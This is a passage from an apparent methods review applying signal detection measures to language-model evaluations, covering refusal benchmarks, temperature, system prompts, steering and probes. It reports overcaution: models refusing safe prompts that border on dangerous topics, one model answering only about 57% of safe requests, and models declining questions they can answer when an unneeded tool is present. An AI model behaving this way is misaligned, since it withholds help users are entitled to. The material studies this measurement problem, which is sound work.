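A common alternative, the 1/(2N) rule, changes only rates of exactly 0 or 1, replacing them with 1/(2N) and 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items in the class. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared this rule with the log-linear rule by simulating 10,000 experiments for each combination of settings. The log-linear rule was usually less biased and always underestimated d′, while the 1/(2N) rule could underestimate or overestimate it. In one simulation with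 a true d′ of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average d′ of 0.56.

Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, preferred the 1/(2N) rule, partly because it leaves most data unchanged. They also cite an objection that Hautus simulated unrealistically extreme criteria. However, some language models have criteria that extreme. The log-linear rule also treats every model in a comparison alike, as long as it is applied to all of them, including those with no rates of 0 or 1.

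GPT-5.6 Sol's published rates can go into the formulas without correction. z(0.66) is 0.41 and z(0.01) is −2.33, so:

d′ = 0.41 − (−2.33) = 2.74

c = −½(0.41 − 2.33) = 0.96

With the log-linear correction, d′ is 2.63 and c is 0.90. With or without the correction, the model separates the two sets of prompts well but leans toward answering. The formula for the optimal criterion gives a c of 0.96 if both kinds of error are equally harmful and safe requests outnumber high-risk ones by about 14 to 1. The ratio is probably much higher in ordinary use, but answering a dangerous request may also do far more harm than refusing a safe one.

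### Attaching an interval

Sol's false-alarm rate of 1% represents only one or two refusals of safe prompts. The next table holds the hit rate at 66%, applies the log-linear correction and varies the number of safe prompts the model refused.

| Safe prompts refused, of 144 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.12 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 2.73 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2.53 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 2.39 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 0.73 |

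Going from no false alarms to one lowers d′ by 0.39, whereas ten more refusals of high-risk prompts would raise it by only about 0.07. The normal curve is so thin near its tail that a small change in the false-alarm rate moves the cut-off a long way. Rounding also matters, because "99%" could mean anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, which puts the uncorrected d′ between 2.58 and 2.99.

The standard formula for the variance of d′ adds the uncertainty from the two classes:

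var(d′) ≈ H(1 − H) / (Nₛ φ(z(H))²) + FA(1 − FA) / (Nₙ φ(z(FA))²)

Nₛ and Nₙ are the numbers of signal and noise items, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The high-risk prompts contribute 0.004 to the variance of d′ and the safe prompts contribute 0.097, or 96% of the total. The standard error of d′ is the square root of that total, about 0.32, so its 95% interval runs from 2.1 to 3.4. The standard error of c is half as large, so its interval runs from 0.65 to 1.27. Four times as many safe prompts would reduce the standard error of d′ to about 0.17, while four times as many high-risk prompts would only reduce it to 0.31.

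This formula is an approximation and can fail when one of the counts is close to zero. Suero and colleagues tested it in 72 simulated conditions with up to 80 items per class. It overstated the variance by more than 140% in some cases, and the error was largest when d′ was high, the samples were small and the criterion was far from 0. Suero and colleagues recommend J. Miller's 1996 method, which computes the z-score for every possible count and weights it by that count's binomial probability. For Sol, this method reduces the standard error to about 0.26 and narrows the interval to 2.2 to 3.2.

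The evaluator can also bootstrap, or resample the items. For each resample, the evaluator randomly draws 398 prompts with replacement from the 398 high-risk prompts and 144 from the 144 safe prompts. Some prompts will appear several times and others not at all. The evaluator recomputes d′ and c with the log-linear correction for each of several thousand resamples, then takes the middle 95% of the values of each as its interval. If two safe prompts accounted for all of Sol's false alarms, about 13% of the resamples would contain neither, and the interval for d′ would be roughly 2.1 to 3.2.

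Resampling should keep each prompt's ten runs together, because ten replies to one question show how consistently the model answers it but little about how it would answer other questions. Treating the 1,440 replies to safe prompts and the 3,980 replies to high-risk prompts as independent would give a standard error of 0.10, about a third of the correct value.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives BioTIER scores for another model, Beam, which refused 64.6% of high-risk prompts and responded as expected to 97.2% of safe ones. Its d′ is 2.29 and its c is 0.77. Sol's d′ is 0.45 higher, but nearly all of the difference comes from the two or three additional safe prompts that Beam refused. Assuming the two results are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to 1.2, so the test does not show which model is more sensitive. Because both models answered the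 same prompts, an evaluator with the item-level results could draw the same prompts for both in each resample, which might narrow the interval.

### Unequal spreads and graded confidence

These calculations all assume that the two evidence curves have equal spreads. Testing that assumption requires extra points on the ROC curve, which graded answers can supply.

Kornbrot (2005), in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, describes the method for people who rate their confidence in each answer. With a language model, the evaluator could ask for a rating from 1, "certainly false", to 6, "certainly true". Counting only ratings of 6 as "yes" gives one pair of hit and false-alarm rates. Counting 5 and 6 gives another, and so on down to 2, so six ratings produce five points on the ROC curve. In this invented example, the evidence for true statements has a mean 2 standard deviations above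 that for false ones and is about 1.43 times as spread out:

| Ratings counted as "yes" | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ from this point | c from this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 5–6 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 1.85 | 0.58 |
| 4–6 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 1.70 | 0.15 |
| 3–6 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 1.55 | −0.28 |
| 2–6 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 1.40 | −0.70 |

An evaluator who saw only the first and last rows might conclude that the model became less sensitive. Plotting z(H) against z(FA) for all five rows gives a straight line with a slope of 0.7. The slope, s, is the spread of the noise divided by the spread of the signal, so equal spreads would give a slope of 1. Points on such a plot can also depart from a straight line, for example if the evidence is not normally distributed or, as Kornbrot points out, if the cut-offs for extreme ratings vary more than the others.

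The measure d_a takes the slope into account by dividing the distance between the means by the root mean square of the two standard deviations:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(FA)]

Every row in the example gives a d_a of 1.62. When the two spreads are equal (s = 1), d_a equals d′. If both distributions are normal, the area under the ROC curve is Φ(d_a/√2).

Unequal spreads could change the ranking of models by sensitivity on BioTIER. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that in early November Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of high-risk prompts and answered 56.7% of safe ones. Its d′ is about 2.5 and its c is about −1.1, so it refuses much more readily than Sol. Assuming equal spreads, Sol is slightly more sensitive, with a d′ of 2.74. But if the slope were 0.7 for both models, d_a would be 2.36 for Sol and 2.83 for Opus 5.5. One pair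 of rates per model is not enough to determine which ranking is right.

### Cacioli's temperature study

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, fitted the unequal-spread model to data from three small language models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Base. Only the first two had been trained to follow instructions. Each answered 8,000 factual questions, 5,000 from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for a total of 168,000 trials across the three models.

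Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. The software divides each token's raw score, x, by the temperature, T, before converting the scores to probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ/T) / Σ exp(xⱼ/T)

At a low temperature, a model nearly always samples the most probable token, and at a high one it samples less probable tokens more often. Cacioli compared changing the temperature to changing the payoffs for a human observer, which should move the criterion without affecting sensitivity. Before collecting data, he registered the prediction that c would change with temperature up to 1.0 while AUC stayed constant.

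In this study, correct answers were the signal and incorrect answers the noise. The evidence was the average log probability per token of the answer the model had written. Sorting answers into 20 bins by this average served the same purpose as confidence ratings and gave a full ROC curve for each condition. The AUC was the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher average log probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

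The prediction failed. AUC rose with temperature for all three models on both sets of questions. The increase from the lowest temperature to the highest was between 0.071 and 0.146, far beyond the margin of 0.016 that Cacioli set in advance. The criterion also moved, from about −2.9 to about −1.4 at the extremes. Accuracy fell in every condition. For example, Llama-3-8B-Base went from 59.2% correct on TriviaQA at temperature 0.1 to 33.6% at 2.0, while its AUC rose from 0.751 to 0.857.

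Changing the temperature cannot shift only the criterion in this design, because it also changes the answers. A person who becomes more cautious in a hearing test still hears the same sounds, but a model at a higher temperature may write "Lyon" where it previously wrote "Paris", which moves the question from the signal class to the noise class. Cacioli attributes the higher AUC to a wider spread of answer probabilities, which separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. The extra errors at high temperatures may also have raised the AUC, since many probably came from unlikely tokens and would be easy to tell apart from correct answers. The change in c is also hard to interpret as a decision, because the models never accepted or rejected their answers. Cacioli kept the bin edges fixed, so a general rise or fall in answer probabilities would appear as a change in criterion.

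This AUC measures how well a model's probabilities separate its correct answers from its errors, not how much it knows. A model that got 10% of the questions right would score a perfect 1 if all its errors had lower probabilities than its correct answers, while a model that got 90% right would score 0.5 if its errors were just as probable as its correct answers. Fluency also affects the measure. When Cacioli measured the probabilities of fixed answers, the official correct answers were generally no more probable than the models' own mistakes, and d_a was close to 0. Against randomly chosen incorrect answers, d_a was between 1.7 and 3.4. The models had information about which answers were right, but their own errors used wording that was already probable for them.

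All 42 conditions had slopes below 1. Cacioli gives the range as 0.52 to 0.84, compared with about 0.80 in studies of human recognition memory. Correct answers therefore seem to have varied more in probability than incorrect ones, perhaps because the models knew some facts well and others barely. The evidence is weaker for the base model. Its slope on TriviaQA was 0.78 at a temperature of 1.0, but the ratio of spreads from the fitted model was 1.17, which suggests the opposite. In the paper's formula for d_a, s multiplies z(H) instead of z(FA), which would be correct only if s were the signal spread divided by the noise spread.

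Cacioli also gave the models 2,000 of the TriviaQA questions as four-option multiple choice and converted the scores to d′. The table shows both sets of TriviaQA results. The first three columns are for a temperature of 1.0, and the third is Φ(d_a/√2).

| Model | Observed AUC | d_a | AUC implied by d_a | Four-option score | Four-option d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 1.39 | 0.84 | 97.5% | 3.31 |
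| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.71 | 1.97 | 0.92 | 94.5% | 2.85 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.84 | 1.45 | 0.85 | 80.4% | 1.91 |

The two kinds of sensitivity match poorly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has the lowest d_a and the highest four-option d′. Across five subject areas, the two measures correlated positively within each model, from 0.46 to 0.84, but none of the correlations was statistically significant. Cacioli attributes this to the small number of subject areas and the near-perfect scores of two of the models. The tasks also differ, since one requires telling a model's own correct answers from its errors, and the other requires picking the right answer from a list with three wrong ones that someone else chose.

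For the two instruction-trained models, d_a is also inconsistent with the observed AUC. Cacioli concludes from d_a that Mistral discriminates better than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct has the higher AUC. He also suggests that instruction training mainly shifted Llama's criterion, because the two Llama versions had similar values of d_a, but their AUCs were 0.77 and 0.84, with intervals that do not overlap. AUC deserves more weight because it does not assume normal distributions, and because Cacioli found that Mistral's d_a changed considerably when he changed the bins.

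### Signs of an unreliable estimate

Four problems can produce a precise-looking d′ or c that means little.

| Problem | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | A rate within a few items of 0 or 1 | More items in that class, or harder ones |
| Mixed difficulty | Errors concentrated in a few topics; d′ changing with the criterion | Separate estimates by topic |
| Grader error | Grading mistakes about as common as the rarer response | Human checks in every class and condition |
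| Different item mixes | c changing while responses to the shared items stay the same | The same items, or matched ones |

When a rate is 0 or 1, the correction and the number of items largely determine the result. With the log-linear correction, a perfect record gives a d′ of 3.96 on 20 signal and 20 noise items and 5.72 on BioTIER. Most of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested answered more than 98% of the safe prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1, which refused only 5.6% of the high-risk prompts, would have a d′ of 1.1 if it refused no safe prompts and 0.5 if it refused two.

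Saturation can also create apparent changes in sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports 72 comparisons between conditions intended to shift models' response bias, and the bootstrap interval for the change in d′ excluded zero in 28 of them. In the 14 comparisons without saturation, c shifted reliably in all 14 and d′ in only three.

Mixed difficulty has a similar effect. Suppose a model has a d′ of 3 on half the signal items and 0 on the other half. The pooled d′ is 1.60 at a false-alarm rate of 5% and 0.67 at a false-alarm rate of 50%. BioTIER has some of this unevenness. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one high-risk theme, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety. Prompts on that theme made up 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious models failed to refuse. Among safe prompts, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness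 with BioTIER* notes that overcautious models mostly refuse those that border on dangerous topics.

Grader error matters most when one response is rare. BioTIER's three graders disagreed on about 4% of replies. A majority vote will settle many of those correctly, but wrongly marking just 1% of the safe answers as refusals would be enough to produce Sol's entire false-alarm rate. In Cacioli's study, a human check of 1,200 judgments found that the rate of missed matches (correct answers that the grading program marked wrong) was 30.1%. Long-winded replies and incomplete lists of acceptable answers caused most of these errors.

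These errors may have lowered the sensitivity estimates more at some temperatures than at others, although Cacioli argues that the effect was equal at all of them. If the program misses a fixed share of correct answers, those answers make up more of the supposedly incorrect class when the model is right more often. Suppose the true AUC is always 0.85 and the program misses 30% of correct answers, regardless of their probability. The measured AUC would be 0.74 when 60% of the answers are correct and 0.80 when 35% are. Some of the reported rise in AUC could therefore have come from grading. Checking the error rate separately at each temperature would show whether it did.

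Changing the items can change c even if the model's threshold stays the same, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two classes. Suppose the safe prompts have a mean of 0 on the evidence scale, the high-risk prompts have a mean of 2, and the model refuses anything above 1.5. Then d′ is 2 and c is 0.5. If the evaluator replaces the safe prompts with more obviously harmless ones with a mean of −1, d′ becomes 3 and c becomes 1.0. The model appears more reluctant to refuse, although it still refuses the same high-risk prompts.

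Matched items reduce this problem. *RefusalBench* (Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic) uses 47 sets of three biology prompts; within each set, the framing of the task stays constant and only the level of risk varies. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) instead scores each question on a shared evidence scale, so the position of a model's threshold does not depend on the midpoint of a particular test.

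## Moving the threshold to test the separation

The formulas for d′ and c turn any pair of hit and false-alarm rates into two numbers, even if the model has no threshold that can move independently of its sensitivity. An evaluator can test for such a threshold by changing something that should affect only the model's willingness to respond, such as an instruction to be cautious or a stated penalty for errors, while keeping the items and the scoring the same. If the separation holds, c will change and d′ will stay roughly the same.

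Psychologists run the same kind of test on people. *Examining Event-Related Potential (ERP) Correlates of Decision Bias in Recognition Memory Judgments* describes three memory experiments in which researchers used instructions to shift the criterion within the same participants. Misleading people about their own memory can also shift the criterion. In *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust*, the average criterion (c) was 0.16 for participants who received no feedback, 0.40 for those whose feedback pointed to false recognitions, and −0.15 for those whose feedback pointed to missed items.

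### Four possible results

Suppose an evaluator adds a sentence to model A's system prompt telling the model to answer "yes" when in doubt, then repeats the opening test. The last row of the table shows the model's original results.

| Result | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only c moves | 80% | 29% | 1.39 | −0.14 | The sentence changed the model's willingness to say "yes" |
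| Only d′ moves | 52% | 2.6% | 1.99 | 0.95 | The sentence changed how well the answers separate true from false |
| Both move | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 | The sentence affected both, or the measurement mixes them |
| Neither moves | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 0.95 | The sentence had no effect, so the separation remains untested |

People usually score higher on recognising objects assigned to them than objects assigned to someone else. *The ownership memory self-reference effect shifts recognition criterion but not recognition sensitivity* reports a shift in c alone, and suggests that people's greater readiness to call their own objects familiar may explain at least part of that advantage.

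When both quantities move, the evaluator has to rule out two artefacts before concluding that sensitivity changed. The intervention may have altered the items as well as the threshold, as temperature did in Cacioli's study by changing the answers themselves. Unequal spreads can also make d′ move when only the criterion has. If the plot of z(H) against z(FA) is a straight line with slope s, then moving along it changes z(H) by s times the change in z(FA). Substituting that into the formulas for d′ and c gives:

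change in d′ = −2 × (change in c) × (s − 1)/(s + 1)

For the earlier example of confidence ratings, the formula gives exactly the fall of 0.60 in d′ between the first and last rows.

If neither c nor d′ moves, the model may be too close to always giving one answer. This happened in 24 of the 72 comparisons in *Represented but misread*, where Jochen Laubrock tested whether models could recognise AI-written text and varied the base rate they were told. Across all 72, c changed by an average of 1.19 and d′ by 0.14, so the separation approximately held.

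The evaluator also needs enough data to show that d′ stayed the same, because a change that is not statistically significant may still be large. The evaluator can decide in advance how big a change would matter, say 0.2, and then check that the 90% interval for the change lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The standard error of GPT-5.6 Sol's d′ on BioTIER was about 0.26. Comparing two prompts with that precision would give an interval of about ±0.6 if the errors were independent, which is far too wide. Using the same items under both prompts should narrow the interval, but the evaluator would probably still need more safe requests.

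### System prompts and refusals

*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that changing only the system prompt can substantially raise or lower a model's refusal rate, and that prompts emphasising safety make models refuse more harmless requests. A change in refusal rate could come from a change in how well the model distinguishes unsafe requests from harmless ones or in how readily it refuses. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured both in 13 models, treating refusal as the positive response and unsafe requests as the signal.

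They wrote eight families of system prompt, each with a different priority: answering, refusing, clarifying, relying on evidence, following the instruction hierarchy, distrusting quoted text, giving safe help, and transforming text without obeying it. Each family had three levels of clarity. A vague prompt only named the priority, an explicit one added conditions for applying it, and the third level also included instructions for uncertain cases. Each combination had three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts.

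Gupta and Tanwisuth gave ten open-weight models the same 850 requests under every prompt. 400 came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 450 from XSTest, which pairs safe requests that look dangerous with unsafe ones. In total, 600 were unsafe and 250 safe. They computed d′ and c for each combination of model, family and clarity, and then estimated how much of the variation each factor explained. They measured this with partial η², which is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained remainder.

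| Factor | Partial η² for c | Partial η² for d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.942 | 0.914 |
| Prompt family | 0.286 | 0.080 |
| Clarity | 0.188 | 0.014 |

Switching from the Answer prompts to the Refuse prompts made all 13 models refuse more readily and lowered the average c from 0.55 to 0.30. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, that shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. Clearer prompts also made models refuse more readily, with average c falling from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.36 for the most detailed ones, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

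Sensitivity varied somewhat between families. Average d′ was 2.46 with Answer prompts, 2.28 with Clarify prompts and 2.25 with Evidence prompts. Because d′ and c are on different scales, the largest gap, 0.21, can't be compared directly with the 0.25 shift in c. A shift of 0.25 in c moves both z(H) and z(FA) by 0.25, whereas a change of 0.21 in d′ can come from moving each by only about 0.1 in opposite directions.

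Some of the variation in d′ may also come from the scoring. Clarifying questions counted as non-refusals, and Clarify prompts raised the share of replies that were clarifying questions from 32% to 47%. Suppose a model refuses 74% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones, and a prompt turns a tenth of the refusals in each class into clarifying questions. Its d′ would fall from 2.39 to 2.23 even though the model hesitated over the same requests as before. This drop is close to the difference in d′ between the Answer and Clarify prompts.

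The evidence is weaker for the frontier models. Because of the cost, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each. When they restricted all 13 models to the same 28 requests, prompt family still explained more of the variation in c (0.215) than in d′ (0.060). But only eight of the 28 requests were unsafe, so changing the response to one of them would shift a model's hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. The main result is better supported for the ten open-weight models, which were tested on all 850 requests and had corresponding values of 0.360 and 0.063.

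The grader was also a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which was itself one of the 13 models. It classified the replies without seeing the requests. A human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 replies (69%) from the frontier models. Most disagreements were about safe help, such as declining part of a request and offering an alternative. The labels matched on 18 of the 21 replies that the rater called refusals, so the refusal counts are probably more reliable than the overall agreement suggests. Nobody checked the labels for the open-weight models in this way.

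### FLIPACT and its fixed zero

The shared evidence scale in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* comes from FLIPACT, a test that Dong and colleagues built so that zero on the scale is the same for every model. Each of its 1,880 questions is about whether using a given tool is wise in a given physical situation.

A rule computes the correct answer. Each situation has a state, v, which is 0 when everything is normal and can be up to three steps away in either direction. Each tool moves the state by a number of steps, m, which is positive or negative depending on the direction. The evidence score is the reduction in distance from normal:

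ΔU = |v| − |v + m|

The answer is "yes" if ΔU is above zero. The questions include sets of four that cross two tools with two states, so that each tool helps in one state and does harm in the other:

| Room | Humidifier (m = +2) | Industrial dehumidifier (m = −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry (v = −2) | ΔU = +2, yes | ΔU = −3, no |
| Dangerously wet (v = +3) | ΔU = −2, no | ΔU = +3, yes |

All four questions require the same knowledge of what the tools do. A model that simply associates humidifiers with good outcomes will get one of the humidifier questions wrong. Language models annotated the tools' properties, so some scores will be wrong. But simulated annotation errors barely changed the models' ranking and tended to make the models look less cautious.

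Dong and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve to each model's answers:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ΔU − τ)))

The slope, a, measures sensitivity. The criterion, τ, is the score at which the curve crosses 50%, and a positive τ means the model approves actions less often than the rule warrants. With a slope of 0.5 and a τ of +2, a model would approve 38% of actions with a score of +1 and 18% of those with a score of −1. Lowering τ to −1 with the same slope would raise those rates to 73% and 50%.

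The 44 open models tested had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a model family, and it correlated at about 0.7 with d′ on three of four other benchmarks that test when a model should act. Only 21 of the models run without step-by-step reasoning had a well-determined criterion, and 18 of those were conservative.

Model size did not determine the criterion. Two versions of Mistral-Small-24B had τ values of opposite sign, +2.18 for version 2501 and −1.10 for version 3.2. Their published accuracies and true-negative rates imply that the older version approved 44% of the warranted actions and 22% of the unwarranted ones, while the newer version approved 76% and 48%. Those rates give a d′ of 0.62 and a c of 0.46 for the older version, and a d′ of 0.76 and a c of −0.33 for the newer one. The accuracies, 61% and 64%, barely reflect this difference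 in behaviour.

The exact value of τ needs caution. It is roughly proportional to c divided by d′, so a model with a c of 0.5 would have a τ of about 1.5 if its d′ were 1, and about 3.1 if its d′ were 0.5. Larger models therefore tend to have a τ nearer zero partly because they are more sensitive. The models also responded more to whether an action would help than to how much. None approved actions scored +3 reliably more often than actions scored +1. In nine of the 21 models, approval did not reach 50% at any score, so their τ is extrapolated from the fitted curve. Dong and colleagues therefore use only the sign and rank of τ.

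### Reluctance to act and preference for "No"

A model may answer "no" because it is reluctant to recommend the action or because it prefers the word. To separate the two, the researchers also asked reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where answering "no" supports acting. Reluctance to act should raise τ under both wordings, while a preference for "no" raises τ under the original wording and lowers it by the same amount under the reversed one. The average of the two values therefore estimates the threshold for acting, and half their difference estimates the word preference.

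Microsoft's phi-4 had a τ of 1.45 under the original wording and an average of about 2.9 under three reversed ones, so its threshold for acting was about 2.2, with a slight preference for "yes". GLM-4-32B's τ went from 2.56 to about −4.3, so its threshold was −0.9 and its preference for "no" was 3.4. GLM-4-32B looked cautious mainly because it tended to say "no" to either question. Values beyond ±3 lie outside the range of the scores, so the sign of the −4.3 is more reliable than its size.

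Of the 16 models tested, three Qwen3.5 models behaved like GLM-4-32B, and the other 12 remained conservative after the correction. An evaluator who used only the original wording would have attributed the same reluctance to all 16.

### Steering, self-distillation and training on labels

Dong and colleagues also tried to move the criterion, c, directly. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict the model's own "yes" and "no" answers. The probe gave them a direction in the activations, and they steered the model by adding this direction back while it worked on other questions. On When2Call, which tests whether a model calls a tool at the right time, steering moved c towards acting in all five models in the main comparison. Mistral-Small-24B's rate of tool calls rose from 37% to 55% of examples, its c fell from 0.39 to −0.13, and its accuracy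 fell by three points.

This is weaker evidence for the separation than it appears, because the researchers chose the steering strength from those that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. In a wider set of 16 models, the shift towards acting was significant in 11, but only four of those also passed every check against alternative explanations, such as the effect of a random direction.

In a second experiment, they trained four models to reproduce the answers of their own steered copies, which built the shift into the weights. They call this criterion distillation. For comparison, they trained the same four models on the correct answers. They used half the questions for training and the rest for testing.

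| Model | Before: a, τ | After distillation: a, τ | After training on labels: a, τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47, +2.33 | 0.55, −2.11 | 1.09, −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75, +1.88 | 0.73, +0.86 | 1.22, +0.18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36, +2.17 | 0.35, +0.30 | 1.56, −0.41 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59, +3.47 | 0.42, +0.19 | 1.16, +0.08 |

Distillation moved τ towards acting in all four models, although the shift in Gemma-3-12B fell just short of significance. It did not significantly change sensitivity in any model, but the data could rule out a change of more than 0.12 in only two of them. Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity and brought the criterion close to zero. It also raised accuracy on the held-out questions by 17 to 24 points, compared with one to five for distillation. The gain in sensitivity did not reliably transfer to other benchmarks.

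The distilled shift did carry over to six other benchmarks, where c moved towards acting in all 23 combinations that the researchers could score. On the five benchmarks where they could compute an AUC from the answer probabilities, the AUC stayed within 0.02 of its original value for every model. This is the study's best evidence that the criterion can move alone, since the researchers did not use the AUC to choose the steering strength.

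One of these results also shows why an evaluator should not rely on a single-point d′. On QuestBench, which asks whether a problem contains enough information to be solved, distillation lowered Qwen3-8B's c by 1.99 and raised its d′ by 0.72. The model's AUC fell slightly, even though the higher d′ suggested that it had become much more sensitive. Given its original ROC slope of 1.42, the formula for unequal spreads predicts that moving the criterion alone would raise d′ by 0.69.

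Accuracy rose by up to six points where the model had been too cautious, and generally stayed level or fell where it had been too ready to act. In the worst case, Mistral-Small-24B lost about ten points on a benchmark where it already approved nearly every warranted tool call.

The shift was partly a preference for "yes", since most of the shift on FLIPACT changed direction under the reversed wordings. To see whether anything else had carried over, Dong and colleagues trained two of the models to copy a version that only favoured the word "yes". On the two benchmarks without a "yes" answer, criterion distillation moved c further than this simpler training did in both models, although the simpler training produced half to three quarters of the effect in one of them.

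### An unnecessary tool

The context can change a model's willingness to answer even without an instruction to be cautious. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 questions that they could answer from memory, such as "What is the capital of Australia?". They then repeated each question with a related but unnecessary tool available, which for the Australia question was a tool for looking up data about places. The share answered correctly fell from 98.2% to 63.5%.

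| Model | Correct without tool | Correct with tool | Called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rarely called the tool, so misuse of the tool cannot explain most of its lost answers. In one case it had correctly identified an anemometer, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. When Paturi and colleagues added an instruction saying that tools were optional and did not limit which questions the model could answer, the average score with the tool rose from 63.5% to 88.0%. That instruction would not have restored knowledge the model had lost.

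On questions that needed the tool, the instruction reduced GPT-OSS 20B's rate of calling it from 94% to 72% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of correct answers from 95% to 87%. Adding an earlier, successful use of the tool to the conversation restored 410 of the 1,056 lost answers but lost 232 others.

These results point to a change in the threshold for answering, but they aren't enough to calculate d′ or c. The models could answer nearly all the questions, and the 55 baseline errors are too few to serve as a noise class. The scoring also combined declining to answer with answering wrongly. A fuller test would add questions that the models usually get wrong and check whether the tool suppressed wrong answers as well as right ones. The researchers ran each question only once per condition and used a Gemini model to grade the answers. Neither limitation is likely to explain a drop of 76 points in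 one model and none in another.

### Does the criterion belong to the model?

Laubrock concludes in *Represented but misread* that a criterion is a property of the model together with the prompt. If so, one test is not enough to show that a model is cautious.

A model's threshold is somewhat consistent within a single kind of test. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, model identity explained more of the variation in c than prompt family did. In FLIPACT, at least 15 of 16 models stayed conservative under each of five rephrasings that kept the meaning of "yes" the same, and the models' ranking by τ changed only moderately.

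The consistency largely disappears between tests. Models' τ on FLIPACT had almost no correlation with their c on When2Call (−0.01) or QuestBench (−0.02). The correlation was 0.51 on a function-calling benchmark, but it fell to 0.21 without the three models with the lowest τ. Even within one test, c can depend on which answers a model can choose from. On When2Call, JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, had a c of −1.15 when it judged whether to call a tool, but 0.02 when it could also choose to ask a question or decline.

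Laubrock's conclusion therefore fits the evidence better than the idea that each model has one fixed level of caution. Models have tendencies that persist when the wording changes, and an intervention can shift c in the same direction on many tests. But the value of c on one test does not predict its value on another.

An evaluator should report c alongside the system prompt, available tools, answer options and items, and should compare models only when all of these match. It helps to measure c with the system prompt and tools the model will have in use, then again with a more cautious prompt and a more permissive one. The report can then give the range of c and the change in d′ between prompts with its interval, or the change in AUC if graded evidence is available. For yes/no questions, it should also include a reversed wording. From Gupta and Tanwisuth's averages of 0.55 for prompts that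 favour answering and 0.30 for prompts that favour refusing, a developer can see how much difference the system prompt can make, which a single average would not show.

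## Reading answers from output probabilities and internal states

A model that answers "yes" to every statement may still distinguish true statements from false ones, because the probability it gives to "yes" can differ between the two. An evaluator who can see these probabilities can measure sensitivity without changing the model's threshold. The model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next, may contain further information that the probabilities don't reflect.

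### Three levels of measurement

The emitted answer is the least informative level, since it shows only which side of the threshold an item fell on. The logit margin also shows how far away the threshold was:

m = log P("yes") − log P("no")

The margin m equals the difference between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no", because the rest of the calculation is the same for both. A model that has to pick one of the two words picks "yes" whenever m is above 0. The model's own threshold is therefore 0, but the AUC of the margin does not depend on that threshold.

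The third level is the activations, which an evaluator reads with a probe. Most probes are logistic regressions that take the activations at one layer, h, and learn a weight for each of them:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The evaluator trains the probe on items with known answers and tests it on others.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) explains how the levels are connected. The margin is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, whose weights belong to the two answer words, and a forced choice between those words depends only on whether the sum is above 0. Each step can lose information but cannot add any. If a model's answers are at chance, the AUCs of the margin and the probe can help show where the information was lost. The examples in the table come from experiments described below.

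| Cause | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | Example | Would a new threshold help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold offset | High | High | 0.6B model on logic problems: 0.89 and 0.96 | Yes |
| Misdirected readout | Near or below 0.5 | High | Apertus base model on negated statements: 0.27 and 1.00 | No |
| No readable information | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | 0.6B model on longer mazes: 0.54 and 0.58 | No |

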